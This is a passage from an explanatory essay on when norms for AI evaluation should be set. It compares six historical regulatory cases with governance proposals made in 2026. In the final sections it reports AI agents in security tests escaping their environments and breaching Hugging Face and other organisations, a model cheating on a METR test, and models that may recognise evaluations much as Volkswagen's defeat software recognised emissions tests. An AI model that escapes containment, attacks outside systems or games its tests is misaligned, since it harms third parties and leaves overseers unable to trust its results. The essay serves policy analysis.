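One objection to embedded evaluation is that evaluators can have plenty of access and still learn little. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. The three outside researchers initially had two days on site and eventually six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

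Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel added that each step from a model to a system to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem Mallen describes by studying records of real use, but a company's own engineers do not use a model in every way the public will.

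These are good reasons to give evaluators more time and better methods, but not to show them less. Despite its limits, the Hugging Face investigation revealed the scale of the attack, which nobody could have worked out by prompting the finished model.

Security is a stronger ground for restrictions. The material that embedded evaluators want would also interest spies and competitors, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators accept this in principle. Apollo's published norms limit sensitive information to as few people as is practical, and the Forum's letter allows redactions for security. The difficulty is stopping a company from using security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

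Transluce's terms leave some room for that. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, though Transluce can tell readers when a redaction has significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be the company's most capable models and outsiders have no other way to examine them. The unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government institute that already handles secret tests, such as AISI, could also receive a copy, and it would not answer to anyone at OpenAI.

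The remaining worry is that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share their outlook or want to join them. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story. Keeping evaluators outside the company would reduce personal ties but would not make them independent, because they would still need the developer's goodwill to see the next model before its release.

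Transluce's pilot shows how this pressure could arise without anyone intending it. Transluce will be writing a report on OpenAI while the two organisations are still working out how much access it will get in 2027. There is no sign that this has influenced Transluce, which published its terms in unusual detail before the pilot began. But OpenAI could easily remove the doubt by settling the terms of the second assessment before it sees the first report.

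## What happened in other fields that acted before or after a scandal?

OpenAI and its assessors are settling their terms before any proven case of evaluation misconduct has forced them to. Biologists also acted before a scandal, on recombinant DNA in 1975 and on human germline editing in 2015. Medical journals, chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators wrote rules after a scandal or disaster. European regulators were already preparing a new emissions test when the Volkswagen scandal broke.

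### Recombinant DNA: Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In a letter published in July 1974, when nobody had been hurt and the danger was still speculative, he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from tumour-causing and other animal viruses.

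About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk, so riskier experiments would need stronger physical barriers and biological ones, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments altogether. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, with four levels of laboratory containment and local committees to review the work.

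The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for most of the research, and an institution that ignored them risked losing its grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many said they would comply. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with cells altered by recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. The NIH penalised him, and he lost federal grants.

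No one has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research, but the guidelines may have done little to prevent one. Later experiments suggested that the risks were much lower than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the restrictions as a mistake. Scientists did agree on a rule within two years, and they mostly followed it. They had also kept the agenda narrow by setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people.

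### Germline editing: a statement without an enforcer

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, and later generations can inherit the change. CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier. In April 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. In their closing statement, the organisers said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad societal consensus on the proposed application.

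In November 2018, just before the second international summit on human genome editing, the Shenzhen biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from infecting his child.

The 2015 statement had no one to enforce it. Its organisers did not fund He Jiankui's work, license his clinic or supervise the hospital involved. China had banned implanting genetically altered embryos in 2003, but the penalties were weak. After the births, a court in Shenzhen found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

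It also lacked a test that anyone could apply, because the organisers did not define "broad societal consensus" or choose someone to declare that it existed. In 2017 the American academies described strict conditions under which trials might become acceptable, but a researcher determined to go ahead could persuade himself that he met them.

The third gap was in detection. Several American scientists knew of He's intentions before the births, and some tried to dissuade him, but there was no international body they could report him to. Researchers also didn't have to register such experiments before starting. The World Health Organization opened a registry in 2019 and in 2021 recommended a way for people to report unsafe or unregistered work. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021.

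Despite the one violation, the statement may have led other researchers to hold back, and they would have had no reason to say so publicly. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not report any pregnancy. He needed official permission, so the case is evidence for the value of a regulator at least as much as for that of the statement.

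### Clinical trials: registration after hidden results

Drug companies could once run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. They could also measure many outcomes in one trial and report whichever looked best, much as an AI company could publish its best private score on LMArena. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant paroxetine failed to help children and might have increased suicidal thinking. The company denied wrongdoing and settled that August.

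In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse to publish a trial unless its investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials that began in or after July 2005. The rule came quickly partly because a registry already existed. Congress had ordered one in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov had opened in 2000, but many sponsors had not used it. Between May and October 2005 the number of trials it listed rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

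The best-known evidence on whether registration changed the results researchers reported comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), and recalculated each trial's effect on its primary outcome, the result the trial was mainly meant to measure.

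| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Registration could have caused this drop by stopping investigators from picking a successful outcome after the trial. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to report that measure as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier 57%. The exact figure depends on whether the two trials with a primary benefit were among the 12.

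Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out some other explanations. The later trials compared drugs with placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons did not explain the change. Most of the later trials had some industry support, which would normally make results more favourable. Unpublished failures were also an unlikely cause, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

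But all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin state that their study design does not allow them to conclude that registration caused the decline.

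Their tables also show that the NHLBI had started funding 18 of the 25 later trials before 2000, so those trials were probably under way before their investigators could register them on ClinicalTrials.gov. If so, registration could have committed investigators to their outcome measures before publication, but not before the trials started. Thirteen of the 25 were published before 2005, so the shift towards null results was visible before the journals' rule took effect, and comparing the 57% with the 8% cannot show what that rule achieved.

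The 8% figure may also be lower than the normal success rate of honestly reported trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) examined 120 very large trials from many areas of medicine, of which 33, or about 28%, found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. It did not test the effect of registration.

Compliance has been uneven since then. A 2007 law required the sponsors of many American trials to post results within a year of completion and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day. Researchers at the University of Oxford checked about 4,200 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and, including late postings, for 64%. The Food and Drug Administration had not fined anyone, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in 2021.

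Journals did not always check the registrations they demanded. Another Oxford project compared the reported outcomes of 67 trials in five leading journals with the registered or planned ones, and found that 58 trials had unexplained differences serious enough to need a correction. The journals published fewer than half of the project's correction letters. A registry lets readers catch a switched outcome, but someone has to make the comparison and an editor has to act on it. Preregistered AI evaluations would need the same kind of follow-up.

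### Responsible Care: the chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989, almost five years after the disaster.

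By then the American industry had a serious reputation problem. In the association's own polling, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The public did not distinguish careful companies from careless ones, so the large firms had a reason to improve the whole industry, or at least its public image.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's rules. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove,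 but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical firms, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the government, weighted by toxicity. They calculated a firm's improvement in one year as:

improvement = (E₁ − E₂) / ½(E₁ + E₂)

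Here E₁ is the first year's emissions and E₂ the second year's. A firm that cuts its emissions from 100 units to 90 improves by 10/95, or about 10.5%. Because the formula divides by the average of the two years, a return to 100 counts as an equally large worsening.

Between 1990 and 1996, members did not improve faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, so they advise caution about claiming that membership did harm. Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business. A poor performer could gain respectability by joining, while outsiders found it harder to tell the good firms from the bad.

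The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have presented its members' share of that fall as the programme's achievement. Comparing members with non-members avoids this mistake. But members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, and the models explained only a small part of why some firms improved more than others.

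Later estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants each year. The range is wide because the estimates correct in different ways for companies choosing whether to join. The same codes may have worked better on accidents because pollution does a company much less harm than an explosion in its own plant.

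Critics had blamed the weak results on the lack of outside checks, and in 2005 the association made third-party certification compulsory. Andrew King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his study with Lenox had played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. Preliminary results in an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) seemed to support his optimism, showing lower emissions after certification.

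The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

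These results count against the idea that outside auditors will make up for a weak standard, though they do not prove that certification achieved nothing. Emissions fluctuate and accidents are rare, so a small benefit could go undetected. The certifiers examined companies' management systems, and a company can have a well-documented system without polluting less. Similarly, an AI lab could pass an audit of whether it followed its own evaluation policy even if that policy set no demanding test.

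Responsible Care is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. As in the 1990s, a fall among members alone does not show how much the programme contributed.

### INPO: nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

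The American nuclear industry responded much faster to its own disaster. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In October a presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying government rules. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that INPO inspected each site every two years, with a team of about 20 that spent two weeks studying the plant's data and another two weeks on site. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers borrowed from other utilities for that inspection. The team observed maintenance,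 training and control-room exercises, and the plant then had to document how it would correct any problems.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant serious problems and a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of plants received a 1.

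Low grades also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the plant owners use, could examine the grades at INPO's office and charged lower premiums for the best plants. It required customers to be active INPO members or show equivalent oversight, and none had ever chosen the second option. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance, even though INPO itself had no power to close a reactor.

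The government could shut down nuclear plants. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO remained dissatisfied after further inspections and letters, and its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut the plant. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox cite the possibility of NRC action as one reason INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO also had far fewer companies to watch, and they competed less fiercely than chemical manufacturers did.

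INPO kept its findings from the public, which may have made operators more candid with inspectors but also left everyone else knowing less. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC, which was issuing about 90 public safety notices a year, had withheld about 12 in two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, but recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

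Nuclear safety improved after INPO's founding. Plants had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level, according to the Deepwater Horizon commission. The commission concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped" but could not say how much. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there are for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. Ownership may also have mattered. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved at reactors after utilities with regulated prices sold them to independent power producers.

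INPO's reach is now less certain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member, but that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of these startups have not experienced an accident that threatened the whole industry, and a former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape. The NRC's chairman has justified plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If both trends continue, the government will rely more on INPO while INPO covers less of the industry.

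### Volkswagen and on-road emissions testing

Until 2017 European regulators approved a new car's exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Manufacturers therefore knew exactly what the test would involve. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised such tests from signals including speed, duration and the position of the steering wheel, which barely moves on rollers. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, pollutants that damage the lungs.

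The United States and the European Union had already banned such "defeat devices", but they lacked a test that the software could not recognise. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models greatly exceeded the emissions limit. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the violation public on 18 September 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

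European officials knew before the Volkswagen emissions scandal of September 2015 that laboratory results were misleading. European Commission scientists had measured high emissions on the road, and in 2011 the Commission set up a working group to develop an on-road test. In 2012 it planned to make the test binding by about 2017. Member states approved the procedure in May 2015, but they had not agreed on the limit cars would have to meet.

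They agreed on one 40 days after the EPA's announcement. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The new rules multiplied this by a "conformity factor" to allow for the difficulty of measuring on the road:

on-road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The factor for new models was 2.1 from September 2017, which allowed 168 mg/km, and 1.5 from January 2020, which allowed 120 mg/km. Governments of countries with large car industries had pressed for leniency, and both figures were looser than the Commission had proposed. The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged them in court and won in 2018, but lost on appeal in 2022 because the judges ruled that they were not entitled to sue.

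The scandal therefore sped up the vote on the limit, but the test did not originate with it, and the starting date stayed close to the one planned in 2012. The scandal's clearest effect was on enforcement. In January 2016 the Commission proposed a new approval law, which the EU adopted in 2018. The law let the Commission test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Later additions to the on-road rules covered cold starts and allowed independent groups to test cars in use. Governments had previously resisted giving the Commission such enforcement powers, so it seems unlikely that they would have agreed as quickly without the Volkswagen scandal.

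Roadside measurements have since shown that diesel cars approved under the on-road test emit far less nitrogen oxide than those approved just before it. This evidence is stronger than that in most of the other cases because it does not rely on manufacturers' reports. However, it does not show how much of the reduction came from the new test and how much from the fear of prosecution that followed the scandal, which cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

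An AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use creates the same problem for an evaluator, and the Delphi study's candidate list includes a check for such awareness. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the test, whereas a model may learn to recognise evaluations without anyone intending it. In that case, finding the behaviour would show that a score was unreliable, but not that the developer had committed misconduct. Europe responded to the Volkswagen case by testing cars on the road. Embedded evaluators who read transcripts of a model's real work are attempting something similar.

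### The six cases compared

The speeds in this table run from the event that prompted action to the first agreed rule.

| Case | Trigger | Who wrote the norm | Speed | Enforcement | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' worry about planned experiments | Scientists, then the NIH | 23 months from the 1974 letter | Loss of NIH funding | No known outbreak, but the risk was probably low |
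| Germline editing | First edited human embryos | Summit organisers | 8 months | None of its own | One known violation; deterrence unknown |
| Trial registration | Lawsuit over hidden drug trials | Journal editors | 3 months | Refusal to publish; fines allowed by a later law | Many more registrations; effect on results unproven |
| Responsible Care | Bhopal | Trade association | Under 5 years in the United States | Self-assessment, then certification | No gain on pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
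| INPO | Three Mile Island | Nuclear utilities | 9 months | Peer pressure, insurance and the NRC | Safety improved, but there is no comparison group |
| On-road emissions test | Known gap between laboratory and road, then Volkswagen | European Commission and member states | Over 4 years for the procedure; limit 40 days after the scandal | Refusal of approval, later fines | Much lower emissions on the road |

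Timing alone does not explain which of these efforts succeeded. Asilomar and the germline statement both came early, but only Asilomar had a funder behind it. INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters, and INPO, which was backed by insurers and a regulator, has the better record. Preparation also helped the journals and the European Commission act within weeks or months of a scandal, because other people had already built a registry and an on-road test.

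Six cases are too few to support a rule about timing, and they are not a random sample. A norm that prevents a scandal also prevents the event that would have made the norm famous. Suppose 100 fields each have a 40% chance of a scandal, 50 of them write a norm early, and an early norm halves the risk.

| | 50 fields with an early norm | 50 fields without one |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals expected without any norm | 20 | 20 |
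| Scandals that happen | 10 | 20 |
| Scandals prevented | 10 | 0 |
| Fields that stay quiet | 40 | 30 |

A historian who studied only the 30 scandals would find that a third of them happened despite an early norm, and might conclude that such norms often fail. The sample would omit the ten scandals that early norms prevented. Studying the 40 fields with early norms and no scandal would not solve the problem, because 30 of them would have avoided scandal anyway. Nothing distinguishes those 30 from the ten where the norm prevented a scandal, so recombinant DNA could belong to either group.

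In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue for creating trusted AI assessors before the first disaster. But their model is TÜV, the German network of inspection bodies, which began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

A different bias makes norms written after a scandal look more effective than they are. An industry usually writes them when its record is unusually bad, and that record may improve afterwards even if the norms do nothing. King and Lenox found that the dirtiest firms tended to improve fastest in the following year, perhaps because some had had an accident that did not recur. People also remember scandals that produced a lasting institution, such as INPO, better than those that changed nothing.

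Better records would reduce the first of these problems. The NIH's case against Cline is evidence that its rules could catch a violation, whereas the absence of outbreaks is not. Evaluators could gather similar evidence about an early norm for AI evaluation by logging each time it led someone to correct a score, disclose a tuned model or repeat a test before release.

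## Do norms for AI evaluation work better before or after a scandal?

History doesn't show whether norms work better before or after a scandal, partly because nobody can identify the scandals that a norm prevented. Acting early and acting late each have plausible advantages. Some evidence about which of these advantages are real comes from the test accidents of 2026, after which leading AI companies made new promises within two months.

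### Why write norms before anything goes wrong?

A scoring rule chosen before a scandal is more likely to reflect what makes a good measurement, because people know less about which rule will favour them. For example, METR could count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in three ways. Before the test was run, developers did not know how their own models would do under each rule. Afterwards, one rule put Sol level with an older competitor and another put it far ahead, so OpenAI and its rivals each had a reason to prefer a particular rule.

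This advantage is only partial, because companies know some of their interests from the start. A small developer can already see that expensive compulsory tests would hurt it more than they would hurt Google.

Setting a norm early also avoids accusing anyone. Arena now requires companies to confirm that they will release the same model they test beforehand. Before Llama 4, this would have been an ordinary technical condition, but now it looks like a judgement on Meta. An accused company may resist wording that implies guilt, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

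A norm written after a false safety claim comes too late to stop the release that the claim supported. In the disputes so far, the harm was mostly a misleading position on a leaderboard. It could be far worse if a developer falsely claimed that its model would not help people make biological weapons. If the developer had also published the model's weights, it could not take them back.

### The Collingridge dilemma

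In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why early action is difficult: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody could then have predicted the car's larger effects with enough confidence to justify controls.

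AI evaluation norms written early can miss later needs, but waiting can make existing practices harder to change. Someone writing rules for chatbot tests in 2022 had little reason to specify how to isolate hundreds of agents that can write and run code. A benchmark becomes harder to change once developers advertise their scores on it, because results under a new scoring rule can't be compared with earlier ones.

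Collingridge recommended choosing options whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. A reporting norm is much easier to reverse than a nuclear power programme, one of the technologies he studied. His dilemma is therefore weaker for many evaluation norms than for the AI systems being evaluated, though it applies in full when a legislature copies a norm into law.

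### What a scandal adds

People who write a norm after a failure know at least one way things can go wrong. They also have the public's attention, and political scientists have studied the effects of such attention.

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A major change becomes likely when the three come together in what he called a policy window. Specialists often keep a proposal ready for years, waiting for a problem to attach it to. The window soon closes because attention moves on or people believe they have dealt with the problem. Kingdon also found that a crisis or disaster rarely put a subject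 on the agenda by itself, and usually strengthened a worry people already had.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effect on Congress depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers pressed for prevention after earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable group, and debate after them centred more on relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

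Evaluation misconduct may be a poor focusing event by this definition. An oil spill is visible on the first day, whereas the LMArena dispute emerged from crawled data and the FrontierMath dispute from a late acknowledgement in a paper. Few people outside the field noticed either. Anyone who postpones a norm until a scandal draws political attention may therefore get only a technical argument about confidence intervals.

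### An illustrative cost model

A simple model can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a group of labs and evaluators can adopt a norm now or wait for a serious episode and write rules afterwards. Acting early is better when:

e·p·H + p·a > c + q·r

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious episode | 0.3 |
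| H | Harm the episode would do | 100 |
| e | Share of that harm an early norm prevents | 0.4 or 0.2 |
| a | Cost of writing rules afterwards | 5 |
| c | Running cost of the early norm | 5 |
| q | Chance that the early norm is wrong | 0.5 |
| r | Cost of revising a wrong norm | 8 |

The left side is the expected benefit of acting early, which is the harm prevented plus the expected cost avoided by not writing rules in a hurry later. The right side is the cost of running the norm plus the expected cost of fixing it. If the norm prevents 40% of the harm, the benefit is 12 + 1.5 = 13.5 and the cost is 5 + 4 = 9, so acting early is better. If it prevents 20%, the benefit falls to 7.5 and waiting is better. The two options are equal when the norm prevents 25% of the harm (e = 0.25).

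The chance of an episode matters as well. At e = 0.4, early action is worthwhile only if p is above 0.2.

Two of the model's assumptions favour acting early. It treats e and q as unrelated, although a wrong norm will probably prevent less harm than a right one. If a wrong norm prevents nothing and half the early norms are wrong, a right one has to prevent half the harm for the average to reach 0.25. The model also assumes that a group with an early norm never has to write new rules after an episode, but in practice it probably would. If it does, the break-even value of e rises to 0.3.

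Nobody has measured how effective any AI evaluation norm is. Trial registries and the chemical industry's safety programme show how hard this would be, since researchers with years of data still could not isolate the rules' effects. People who disagree about when to set norms may therefore agree about the danger and differ only on whether a norm adopted before a scandal would change anyone's behaviour.

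### What existed before the July incidents?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI found that its agents were likely responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

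By then the field had a good deal on paper.

| Date | Norm or proposal | Status in mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments on risk thresholds | Voluntary promise |
| December 2025 | AEF-1, minimum conditions for outside evaluations | Voluntary standard |
| January 2026 | Transparency reports under SB 53 | Law in California |
| February 2026 | International Network's list of evaluation practices | Advice |
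| June 2026 | Practices from the Delphi study | Advice |
| June 2026 | Amodei's call for compulsory outside testing | Proposal |
| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis's plan for a standards body | Proposal |

The June proposal came with an essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

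Hassabis's plan appeared two days before Hugging Face's disclosure. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 14 July that the body Hassabis proposed would also be able to slow the industry if necessary. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier models, and start-ups and universities working below that level would be exempt. Frontier labs would also be encouraged to vet key staff and fund safety research adequately.

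These norms were weakest where the July failure occurred. Evaluators had agreed on a lot about how to describe a result, but on much less about how to keep a test from reaching the outside world. Little of the advice behind the Delphi study concerned the set-up that runs a test, and the study's literature review left out tests of agents. The fuller guidance that the International Network published in July, five months after its first list, also left out tests of agents.

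Collingridge would have predicted a gap like this, which supports waiting. But ignorance explains only part of the gap. The idea of isolating a dangerous experiment was already fifty years old, since biologists wrote containment levels into their guidelines in 1976.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September, 58 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. He also worried that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as those in July could do catastrophic damage. He estimated that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

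Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
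- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk endorsed the call but expected research to continue at its usual speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Zuckerberg still saw no need for the industry to coordinate.

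Anthropic acted on its pledge within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work. The company had also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the target of the July attack. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to Anthropic's own risk assessors' access.

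Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined Canada and five other countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", agreeing to permit some independent testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

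Public attention produced promises quickly, but they partly weakened in practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the pledge of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect. This is more evident in OpenAI's pilot than at Anthropic.

Legislation moved even more slowly. Congress was out of session until after the November midterm elections, so lawmakers could not vote during part of the policy window. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both pointed to their own recent decisions to pause tests or releases. By then, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei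 in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

A safety pledge may change little even if a company keeps it in full. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She wanted a duty to fix what they find, measurement standards, and a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks.

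### How much of this was already in a drawer?

Most of the later proposals had earlier versions, though the evidence of a direct link varies.

| After the July incidents | Earlier version | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
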